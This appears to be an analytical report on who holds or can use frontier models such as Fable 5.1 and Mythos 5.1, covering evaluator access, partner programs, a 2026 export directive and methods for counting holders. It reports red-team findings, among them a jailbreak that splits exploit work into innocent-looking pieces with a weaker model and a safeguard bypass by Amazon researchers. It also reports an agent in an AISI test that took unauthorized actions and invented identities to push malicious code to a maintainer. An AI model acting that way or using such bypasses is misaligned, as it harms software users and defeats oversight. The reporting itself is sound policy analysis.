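1. A government that uses a company's service depends on the company's usage policies, its finances and its supply of staff with security clearances.
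2. Any of these can change against the government's wishes.
3. A model whose weights the government holds goes on working regardless.
4. Therefore a government should hold the weights, and models with published weights are the easiest way to do so.

The third step is right, for the same reason that a stolen copy keeps working. The conclusion about published weights is weaker. Grogan claims that open models have caught up with the frontier, which would mean a government loses nothing by choosing them. But the Pentagon, which can download any open model, has also made an effort to obtain closed ones, presumably because it thinks they are better for some of its work. An open model is also available to every rival government.

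The dispute is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic refused to loosen its terms but did not switch Claude off, and the Pentagon went on using it for more than seven months. Michael concluded instead that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. Having several competing suppliers gives a government much of the independence that Grogan wants, without a copy of its own. Sankar said that replacing Claude had no operational impact, though he has an interest in saying so because Palantir sells the ability to switch between models. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the long delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

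The risk of theft is another argument for government involvement. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that most developers are at the second or third of RAND's five security levels, while only the fifth would stop the most capable states. Reaching the fifth level could take five years of research and investment that companies have little incentive to undertake, so governments would probably have to help with money and expertise. This is a good reason for governments to guard the developer's copy, but not for giving them their own, which would also need protection.

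The main objection to a government copy is that nobody outside can monitor or withdraw it. Under OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, the model runs in the cloud with OpenAI's own safeguards. The company says this lets it update its classifiers and check for itself whether the military is respecting the agreed limits. If the Pentagon broke the contract, OpenAI could terminate it. If the Pentagon had a disconnected copy, OpenAI could still terminate the contract, but the model would keep answering questions. OpenAI also couldn't repair a fault remotely, so someone would have to bring the fix to the site in person.

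OpenAI accepted these disadvantages at Los Alamos a year before it argued for cloud-only deployment at the Pentagon. The two positions are compatible if the risk depends on the user. Los Alamos is one site with cleared staff and a long history of guarding secrets, and OpenAI said it would review how the laboratories used the model. The Pentagon has far more users and wanted the models for nearly any lawful purpose.

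A compromise would be a sealed copy with a key that expires. The government would run the model on its own isolated machines, and the developer would supply a new key every few months, perhaps after an inspection by staff with clearances. But this gives the developer the power that Grogan wants to take away. A government that fears losing its model during a war will not want a copy that stops working if the developer declines to renew the key. Developers that fear misuse, however, will not want to hand over a copy that keeps working without renewal.

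Inspectors general, courts and legislators can in principle examine secret programs, so their oversight could replace some of the developer's monitoring. In the United States, they would currently have little information to work with, if a senator has to write to the Secretary of Defense to ask what the contracts contain. Until that changes, a government copy is easiest to justify at a place like Los Alamos, where the work cannot leave an isolated network and there are few users. For general military use, a classified cloud with several suppliers gives the government most of the independence it would get from its own copy, and leaves the developers some way to notice abuse.

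## Evaluators, agencies and partners given use with fewer safeguards

Most outsiders who can use a frontier model without its full safeguards never receive the weights. They include testing firms, government institutes, and companies that want to find flaws in their own software before hackers do. They send requests to a copy that the developer or a cloud company runs, so they don't add to the number of copies, and they count as holders only under the use view.

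Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons if they had it without safeguards. But models in the same family also help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations a restricted model, Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. R&D World (2026) reports that about 50 partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, and that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

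### Levels of evaluator access

An evaluator who tests only the public version of a model learns how well the safeguards work, but may learn little about what the model can do without them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts types of access by how much of the model an evaluator can see. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written-out reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. White-box access adds a full view of the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it.

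They combine these with two other things that evaluators need, information and time, to define three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a very large jump in capability or a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

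The information can include internal test results, details of the safeguards and facts about the training data. The time allowed ranges from less than a week to more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and one other evaluator had less than a week to evaluate an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These levels of access don't match the grades of holding. One evaluator may have black-box access to a helpful-only version, which answers nearly everything, while another has grey-box access to a version with all its classifiers on. The first evaluator sees less of the model but could do more damage with it. A count depends mainly on which safeguards are off and whether the evaluator has the files.

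| What the evaluator gets | What it is useful for | Grade of holding |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with the public safeguards on | Looking for jailbreaks | None |
| Queries with classifiers off, or to a helpful-only version | Measuring what the model can do | Unrestricted use |
| A view of some internals, with classifiers off | Getting more precise results from fewer trials | Unrestricted use |
| Retraining through an interface | Removing refusals and looking for hidden abilities | Unrestricted use |
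| The weight files | All of the above, on the evaluator's own machines | Possession |

Charnock and colleagues favour giving evaluators more access, mainly because shallow tests can miss dangerous abilities, but they also list several risks. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of a model to carry out a cyberattack. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think interfaces, contracts and vetting can probably contain these risks. This seems right for theft, since an interface can offer most white-box tools without releasing any weights. Their view is less convincing for misuse, because an evaluator with a helpful-only version doesn't need to steal anything. The developer has to rely on vetting and on monitoring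 what the evaluator does.

A government institute may also not want a developer to read its test questions about biological weapons, while the developer doesn't want the institute to read its weights. A secure enclave, a protected area of a machine that works on the same principle as confidential computing, can keep both secret. Each side sends in its material encrypted, the test runs inside, and only the results come out. AISI and Anthropic have run a trial in which neither saw the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everybody to be online at the same time, and that tools of this kind probably have to become more efficient at large computations before developers can depend on them. If that happens, evaluators could get very deep access to a model without possessing it.

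### Who tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic ran most of the tests of its September models itself. Anthropic names several outside organizations that also used them:

| Tester | Version | Access | Holder on the use view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities | Mythos 5.1 | Queries with visible reasoning for 10 working days, plus internal information | Probably |
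| Participants in an exercise by Frontier Design Group | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version | Queries, with web search and research tools | Yes |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | Queries with safeguards on | No |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Queries with safeguards on | No |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Automated attacks with safeguards on | No |

METR had black-box access to the model but a good deal of information about it. It received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic employee, and used a source that it said it could not disclose. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this is AL1 for model access and closer to AL2 for information.

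Frontier Design Group's exercise paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Outside experts in chemical and biological weapons also tried to plan attacks using the model, mostly the same helpful-only version. That version has different weights from Mythos 5.1, but counting its users as holders of the same model seems reasonable because it has nearly the same knowledge and refuses fewer requests.

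The last three testers in the table worked with Fable 5.1's safeguards on because they were trying to break them. Trajectory Labs used about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did get one by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from two of 200 questions. These results suggest that counting the approved partners is useful, because if jailbreaks were easy, anyone could have roughly the same access. However, the results come from Anthropic's summaries of the work, and a patient attacker could spend more than 74 hours.

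Other organizations, such as SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics, helped design tests, but that alone doesn't put them on the list, because designing tests for a model doesn't require access to it. The outside evaluators of Mythos 5.1 therefore add at least two organizations, plus the weapons experts, and probably no more than a few dozen people. The list is best treated as a minimum.

### Government testers and the order of June 2

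Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access than private evaluators. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, unreleased configurations, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and data about the classifiers.

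When AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access for its 2026 test, it also disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. One agent invented identities to try to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, which a human rejected. Anthropic then declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Neither side has said whether AISI will get access later. AISI therefore held Mythos 5, but there is no evidence that it has held Mythos 5.1.

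The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It tested the safeguards of Fable 5, the public model released in June. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to R&D World, asks developers to let the government use certain advanced models for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive them. The government would therefore get these models before Glasswing partners, and well before the public.

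The order describes this arrangement as voluntary, and a lawyers' analysis on Mondaq (2026) notes that it expressly creates no requirement for a licence or advance clearance. A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects to this secrecy but does not claim that government access is illegitimate. It points out that the European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models. But the EU's powers are set out in a published law, whereas nobody outside the US government can see the American threshold.

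The number of holders the order adds is unclear. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to both its models and their safeguards. It also promised computing power for their research and staff to work alongside government evaluators. The company had dealt with the Treasury, two White House offices, the Department of Commerce and several national security agencies while the order was taking shape. Those dealings don't show that the agencies used its models, so only CAISI is a clear addition, though there may be others.

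In September 2026, developers promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. A count would need to treat them separately. If they can query models with safeguards off, they have unrestricted use, like many employees. If they can also request access to the weights, they belong on the permission view's list. No evaluator in the table above belongs on that list.

### The June 2026 directive and the suspension

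Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Like their successors, they were one model with two levels of safeguards. Only a few Glasswing partners received Mythos 5.

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that it came from the Department of Commerce (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

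Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models, including Mythos Preview, were not affected.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

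Anthropic's argument against the directive went roughly like this:

1. The bypass was narrow. It produced one kind of output and did not open up hacking in general.
2. Weaker models that anyone could use, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities.
3. No developer can currently make a model immune to every narrow jailbreak.
4. Therefore a rule that recalls a model because of a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

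The second step is the most important, and Anthropic supported it with tests. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly needed the claim to be true, but others could easily repeat the tests.

The government had a better case for acting quickly than for the order it gave. On the day it learned of the bypass, it may not have known whether the method was narrow, and a short suspension does less harm than a wave of cyberattacks. But a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. A ban on foreigners would have cut off foreign defenders and some of Anthropic's own engineers while leaving everyone else able to exploit the flaw. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted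 a transparent process set out in law.

On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The next day, after nearly three weeks in which Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic restored it worldwide on its own services, with the cloud platforms to follow. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

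The lawyers' analysis on Mondaq describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data, presumably so it could obey a similar order without cutting off all users.

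The episode shows unusually clearly how the three views of holding differ. On the use view, the number of outside holders of Mythos 5 fell to zero within hours and then partly recovered. On the reach view, the number barely changed, because suspending a service doesn't remove the weights from anyone's machines. The effect on the permission view is less clear. The directive covered "all access" by foreign employees. Taken literally, that would include engineers who work on the weights, but in its statement Anthropic discusses only the effect on customers.

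### Counting partners from April to November

The best-known figure for Project Glasswing is about 200 organizations. This is the sum of the original 50 or so partners and the expansion Anthropic announced on June 2, which covered about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* also gives a total of roughly 200.

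But that figure is for the project while Mythos Preview was its main model, and later models went to fewer partners.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Outside organizations with the newest Mythos model |
|---|---|---|
| April | Glasswing starts with Mythos Preview | About 50 |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces the expansion | About 200, once all have joined |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 comes out | "A small number" of partners |
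| June 12 | The directive takes effect | None |
| June 26 | The government approves a first group | A set of US organizations |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 comes out | A set of US organizations |
| November | Mythos 5.2 is the current version | Vetted organizations, through two application programs |

At its release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organizations, and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the newest version, describes the group that could use 5.1 as small. A few dozen organizations seems a fair guess. A total of 200 would be surprising, so reports should not give that figure as the number of organizations that have 5.1.

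The number may have grown since then. Anthropic now takes applications through a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. The cyber program covers Mythos 5.1 and its successor. Applicants need not be Glasswing partners, so the number of Glasswing partners is no longer an upper limit. The cyber program also offers advanced cyber capabilities on two cheaper model lines, Opus and Sonnet. An organization that has only those should not count as a holder of Mythos 5.1.

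In April OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners, and it also restricted its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, over concerns about biological weapons. Its equivalent of Glasswing is Daybreak. By November Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5.2 with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, so the practice has lasted beyond one generation of models. Daybreak needs its own count, partly because many companies could be in both programs, and adding the two lists together could greatly overstate the number of organizations.

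RUSI reports complaints from security researchers that they do not understand what type of access developers have given them, or how freely they may test a model. If partners were surveyed about whether they had unrestricted use, their answers might therefore be unreliable.

### Does the White House choose the partners?

In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now require government approval through a program called Gold Eagle. The White House says participation is voluntary.

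Anthropic's public statements give some support to CNBC's sources. While the export controls were in force, the government decided who could have Mythos 5. Even after the government lifted them, Anthropic restored the model only to the US group, not to all the Glasswing partners, and said it was coordinating with the government to include other domestic and international partners. Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 two months later contained much the same statement, according to tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates. Mondaq also refers to reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a smaller group of approved organizations.

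However, the executive order disclaims any licensing power, and nobody has identified a legal instrument that has required approval since June 30. Anthropic has its own reasons to be careful about who gets the model, and the government seems unlikely to decide every case. Mythos 5 was also restricted to selected US organizations, yet AISI tested it, so the restriction cannot fully explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic was inviting applications to its own verification programs, and its product page mentioned no government role in them.

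Both accounts may be accurate. A developer can agree to submit its list voluntarily and still feel unable to refuse, especially if it has recently had 90 minutes to withdraw its best model. RUSI similarly warns that the government can command what companies now offer voluntarily. The government most likely had something close to a veto over foreign partners between June and September. The evidence that it picks individual American companies is much weaker, because it comes mainly from two unnamed people. If the government does approve the lists, it also has a more accurate count of these holders than anyone else outside the companies can make.

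### What partners still cannot do

The model that partners get still refuses most harmful requests. To measure Mythos 5.1's built-in refusals, Anthropic tested it without the outer safeguards on clearly harmful requests from 16 areas in seven languages. The model avoided giving harmful help about 94.7% of the time, compared with 99.5% on Anthropic's consumer app, where it has written instructions for handling sensitive topics. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged the user but included too much detail.

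Each program relaxes the outer safeguards only for its own field. In September the Life Sciences Verification Program relaxed the biological safeguards, while the cyber program was due to include Mythos 5.1 "in the near future". A biologist and a security analyst could both have Mythos 5.1, although the biologist might still be unable to get help with an exploit. A careful count would therefore keep a separate list of users for each safeguard.

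It is less clear what is still blocked for an approved security team. Anthropic divides dangerous cyber work into prohibited uses and high-risk work that could serve attack or defence. It blocks the high-risk work "at general access", which implies that approved teams can do this work but are still blocked from prohibited uses. But it also wrote that its results with all safeguards off reflect what people with Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity can get, which would mean that little is blocked for them in practice.

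Anthropic relies instead on monitoring what partners do. It normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for this purpose. Some customers in the cyber program already have an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data, and they may keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until a new system is ready. That system would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic is less able to investigate past misuse by these customers, although they are among the users with the fewest safeguards.

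### How many people a partner represents

The number of people at each partner who can use Mythos 5.1 is not public. Anthropic vets "individuals and organizations", but approving a company doesn't reveal how many of its employees will use the model. The users could be a team of nine, like the invented hospital group's, or several hundred engineers at a large software company.

| Approved organizations | 5 users each | 100 users each |
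|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The range for people is much wider than the range for organizations. Most partners would probably have closer to five people with access than 100, because finding and fixing vulnerabilities is specialist work, but a few very large partners could account for most of the total. For Mythos 5.1, a few hundred to a few thousand people seems plausible, which is similar to the number of Anthropic employees who may have unrestricted use.

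A list of approved users would also be incomplete, because people outside it have used a Mythos model on at least one occasion. A partner may share one API key among a team or build the model into an internal tool, and the developer then sees only one account. In June, Anthropic could count its accounts but could not tell which of the people using them were American.

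## Making the count from public documents

Nobody publishes a register of who holds a frontier model, so an outsider has to assemble one from documents that companies and governments wrote for other purposes. For example, cloud companies publish region lists to help customers place orders, and Anthropic wrote its prospectus for investors. An outsider can estimate from these documents how many organizations hold Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but the number of people is much less certain.

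### The method in six steps

1. Fix the model, the date and the grade of holding. "Who has Claude?" is too vague to answer, but "Who had unrestricted use of Mythos 5.1 on September 30, 2026?" has a definite answer, even if only Anthropic knows it.
2. List every organization that might hold the model at that grade. Doubtful cases belong on the list too, since step 4 gives them less weight.
3. Merge duplicates, so that a company with several roles or subsidiaries counts once.
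4. Mark each entry as confirmed, stated by one party, or inferred. An entry is confirmed if the developer and the holder both say so, or if an independent record supports one of them. It is inferred if neither says so but other facts point to it.
5. Estimate how many people at each organization have that grade of holding.
6. Add up the entries and give a low and a high figure as well as the best estimate.

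The date matters because the list changes quickly. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model, and had moved Claude Security from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2. A count of who "has Mythos" in November could therefore combine the holders of two different models. The running example uses September 30 because the headcount thezvi found in Anthropic's prospectus is for that day.

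Entries for the same organization need to be merged. Amazon sells Claude on Bedrock, rents machines to Anthropic, owns shares in it, and employs researchers who had access through Project Glasswing, so copying names from four lists would count Amazon four times. Google would also appear more than once. Subsidiaries can cause double counting too. Anthropic names Anthropic Ireland, Limited in its system card as the official provider of its models in the European Economic Area, but the two count as one developer.

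The roles should stay separate when counting people, though. An Amazon engineer who maintains Bedrock and an Amazon researcher who uses a Mythos model to look for software flaws are probably different people with different grades of holding. The count therefore needs a separate line for each role, even though Amazon is one organization.

### The formula

For a given grade of holding, the expected number of holders is

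H = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + … + pₖnₖ

Here k is the number of organizations on the list, p is the probability that an organization holds the model at that grade, and n is the number of people there who would have that grade if it does. Setting every n to 1 gives a count of organizations instead of people.

Suppose three organizations might have unrestricted use of the model made by Alder, the invented developer. The numbers in this example are also invented.

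| Organization | Evidence | Probability | People | Expected holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Confirmed | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Government agency | Stated by one party | 0.8 | 20 | 16 |
| Software company | Inferred | 0.3 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | | | 79 | 40 |

The expected number is 40, but the true number must be 9, 29, 59 or 79, depending on whether each of the two doubtful organizations has access. If one having access doesn't affect the chance that the other does, the most likely number is 29, with a probability of 56%. This is why the last step calls for a range. A reader who saw only "40" would not know that more than half of it depends on weak evidence about one software company and one side's statement about an agency.

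The formula gives the right average even if the doubtful entries are related, but the range may change. For example, the agency and the software company might both be waiting for the same official to approve their access. Then they will probably both have it or both lack it, which makes 9 and 79 more likely and the numbers in between less likely. So it is risky to assume that errors in a long list will cancel out. If someone making the count overestimates how many employees a typical partner lets use the model, the estimate for every partner will be too high.

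The probabilities are judgments. Reasonable starting values are near 1 for confirmed entries, 0.8 for entries stated by one party, and 0.3 for inferred ones, adjusted for the details of each case. The person making the count should publish these numbers so that anyone who disagrees can change one and recalculate the total.

### What each kind of document can show

| Document | What a reader can learn from it | What a reader cannot learn from it |
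|---|---|---|
| Cloud region list | Where customers can order a model, and sometimes where it runs | How many copies there are, or who can read them |
| List of data subprocessors | Which companies handle customers' data for the developer | Which of them store weights |
| Securities filing | Large suppliers, major investors and total staff | Which model runs on which supplier's machines |
| Procurement database | That an agency signed or paid for something | Whether anyone installed a copy |
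| System card | Some of the outside testers, and which version they used | Whether the list of testers is complete |
| Press release | That a product or program existed on a certain date | Whatever the company prefers to leave out |

A data subprocessor is a company that handles personal data for a supplier that is handling it for a customer. Many software companies publish a list of their subprocessors because European privacy law gives business customers a say in who handles their data. A company that hosts a model handles the prompts customers send to it, so a developer's list should include the hosts of its own service. But the list should also include a company that only answers support emails, and it might not include a data center used only for training. It may also omit a host such as Amazon if customers buy the model from Amazon directly, since Amazon then isn't handling their data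 for the developer.

Routing details in a region list can indicate which regions hold a copy of a model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the technical page for the model on Bedrock, lists 35 regions from which customers can send it requests. Two are GovCloud regions, which Amazon runs for US government customers and their contractors. None of the other 33 has an option to process requests only in the region where they arrive. Customers in the United States and Canada can keep their requests within that area, where AWS names six possible destinations. Virginia, Ohio and Oregon take requests from all six, while Northern California and the two Canadian regions each take only requests that start there. GovCloud West has an option to process requests locally, which makes it the seventh region with evidence of a copy.

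The page is not evidence that the other 28 regions hold a copy, because customers there mostly have to use global routing and AWS does not name the global destinations. A fair reading is that Amazon runs Fable 5.1 in at least seven regions and perhaps in as many as 35. GovCloud West adds a government-oriented location, but Amazon operates it, so it doesn't make any agency a custodian.

Securities filings are good evidence of contracts because companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits and penalties. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, an article on a Kenyan news site, lists seven companies whose computing contracts, worth roughly $637 billion in total, appear in Anthropic's prospectus. Six of them rent out machines and the seventh, Broadcom, only leases chips, so a count of custodians should start from six.

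The filings of a developer's suppliers are also useful. While Anthropic's own filing was still confidential, Augment noted that SpaceX's filing had revealed Anthropic's computing contract with xAI, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month. Supplier filings may be the best source on OpenAI for now. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June and should list by early 2027. Outsiders can't yet read its prospectus, but they can read what Microsoft and other listed suppliers disclose.

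Press releases can lead a reader to count too many holders or too few. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, lists the model as available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A reader could easily count three hosts, but Microsoft only resells this model. The announcement also mentions that Millennium, an investment firm, tested Fable 5.1, and that two outside organizations checked proteins designed by Mythos 5.1. Testing Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on does not make Millennium a holder, and the two organizations needed only the protein designs. The announcement gives no names or numbers for those who clearly belong in the count, describing them only as "a set of US organizations" and the "first participants" in the biology program.

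Procurement databases have the gaps and false entries that Poulson found, and a system card lists only the testers that the developer chooses to mention, so both are more useful for adding names to the count than for ruling them out.

### Estimating holders that no list names

A researcher with two independent lists of holders can estimate how many holders are missing from both by counting the names the lists share. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then later count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

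Suppose one researcher compiles a list of 20 organizations with unrestricted use of Alder's model from the organizations' own announcements. Another compiles a list of 15 from government records. Ten organizations are on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) The first list contains 10 of the 15 names on the second, or two thirds of them. If it also contains two thirds of all the holders, then its 20 names are two thirds of the total:

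20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists together name 25 different organizations (20 + 15 − 10), so an estimated five more holders are on neither list. Even if the method's assumptions hold, an estimate from lists this short would typically be off by three or four organizations by chance.

The main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a holder's chance of being on the other. Every holder also needs some chance of being listed, ideally about the same chance, and the group of holders must not change between the two lists. These assumptions fail for frontier models in at least two ways.

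One problem is that the method misses holders with secret contracts, because it can only estimate unlisted holders that could have appeared on a list. If Alder has also sold access to eight intelligence agencies that never appear in any public document, the real total is 38, but the estimate is still 30 because the two lists and their overlap stay the same.

Copied press releases cause a different error. If the second researcher took most of her names from the same announcements as the first, the lists will overlap more than independent lists would. With 14 names in common, the estimate falls to about 21, which is exactly the number of organizations the two lists name. The researchers would conclude that they had found everyone, when they had really found the same announcements. (Lists with different specialities have the opposite effect. If one covered mainly hospitals and the other mainly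 banks, they might share only two names, and the estimate would jump to 150.)

Anthropic's computing suppliers are a real example. A Wall Street Journal report on the draft prospectus, which thezvi quotes, names five: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda. Kahawatungu names seven, including those five. The formula gives an estimated total of 5 × 7 / 5 = 7, which matches the number already named. This is no evidence that the list is complete, because both lists come from versions of one document, and a supplier that Anthropic left out of its prospectus could not be on either.

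There aren't two full lists of the partners that have Mythos 5.1 to compare. A researcher might build one list from companies' announcements of their own participation and another from public credits for software flaws found with the model. These lists would be more independent of each other than two news reports, though a company that likes publicity would tend to appear on both.

Some holders are missing from the developer's own list too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic did not know contractors had used Mythos Preview without authorization until it received an outside tip. No partner list, system card or filing published before then could have included them, and the two-list method would also have missed them.

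### What the law makes developers disclose

Laws on frontier AI could make much of this research unnecessary, but they mostly require developers to describe how they protect model weights, without requiring them to say who has the weights.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models would produce the most useful record. Its registry of the places that store unreleased weights is nearly a list of custodians. The word "unreleased" probably covers Fable 5.1, since Anthropic sells access to the model but has never published the weights. The code also asks developers to limit access to the people and software that need it, and to check those permissions at least every six months. A developer that does this properly should know its number under the permission view. The public does not see the registry or the permissions, however. Developers publish at most summaries of their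 safety documents, and they may remove sensitive details. (Anthropic also signed a second EU code in July 2026, but its announcement shows that this one is about marking AI-generated text and has nothing to do with weights.)

California's SB 53 makes more information public. Large developers must describe how they secure weights and state, with each new model, how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it. This gives developers one reason to mention testers in their system cards. But they can meet both requirements without naming any host or partner, and the law lets them redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

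New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on published safety plans and serious-incident reports to the state, so it gives outsiders another description of security practices. Illinois's SB 315 would help a count only if it requires developers to name the organizations that have copies or unrestricted use, and if the public can read those names. Security plans or audit certificates alone would not identify any more holders.

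Anthropic's documents follow this pattern. The company has one Frontier Compliance Framework for both the California law and the European code. Anthropic says the framework sets out its technical and organizational protocols for assessing and reducing risk. Its February 2026 risk report has a section on model weight security, with an overview and a list of notable controls. The report also has an appendix that Anthropic redacted completely, including the title.

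Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public list of buildings that contain the weights would help thieves choose a target. The number of organizations with custody of the weights, or with unrestricted use of them, would help thieves very little, but no law discussed here clearly requires a developer to publish it.

Independent audits could provide such numbers without exposing the details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety and security claims using confidential material such as governance records, data on how the company allocates its computing power, and staff interviews. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. An auditor could compare a developer's list of hosts with its contracts and access logs, then publish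 only the totals.

This would be a large improvement on current practice. Brundage and colleagues write that developers now usually give outsiders access to confidential information under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence what the outsiders publish. But at the lower of the four levels of assurance they propose, auditors would still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Only the highest level would rule out serious deception, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider the top two levels feasible yet. An audit can also become misleading within days or weeks. This is a particular problem for a list of holders, because one new hosting contract can make it wrong.

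### Do Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights?

If the two models have the same weights, one list of custodians covers both, so it helps to check this before adding anything up.

Anthropic says in its system card that they do, and its launch announcement also calls them the same model. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as "the same underlying model" and says it retains its full abilities in hacking and biology. AWS is a second company that handles the model itself, but it published this description on launch day and may have taken the wording from Anthropic, so the description is weaker support than it looks.

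The technical details don't support another possible reading of "retained", that Anthropic removed some abilities from Fable 5.1's weights. AWS says that on Bedrock, classifiers block certain requests to Fable 5.1, and the customer's software receives a refusal notice with the category of the restriction. Such a system operates outside the weights, so it doesn't require different ones. Anthropic also has no obvious reason to invent the claim that the weights are shared, since it makes Fable 5.1 a more attractive target for thieves. This report counts the shared weights as confirmed, though nobody outside the companies has compared the files.

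Every custodian of Fable 5.1 is therefore also a custodian of Mythos 5.1, even a data center that only serves Fable 5.1 to the public. The counts for the two models differ only for unrestricted use.

### The combined count

The table gives estimates for September 30, 2026. Each cell with three numbers gives the low, middle and high figures.

| Who | Grade | Model | Organizations | People | Evidence |
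|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff with access to the weights | Possession | Both | 1 | 20 / 170 / 3,000 | Company confirmed; number of people inferred |
| Cloud and data center companies | Custody | Both | 2 / 3 / 6 | 200 / 930 / 3,000 | Amazon confirmed; others and number of people inferred |
| Outside licensees | Licence | Both | 0 | 0 | No sign of any |
| Government sites and customers' own machines | Possession or custody | Both | 0 | 0 | No sign of any |
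| Anthropic's staff who can avoid the public safeguards | Unrestricted use | Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 170 / 3,000 / 5,300 | Inferred |
| Approved partners | Unrestricted use | Mythos 5.1 | 20 / 40 / 60 | 200 / 1,000 / 3,000 | Program stated by Anthropic; numbers inferred |
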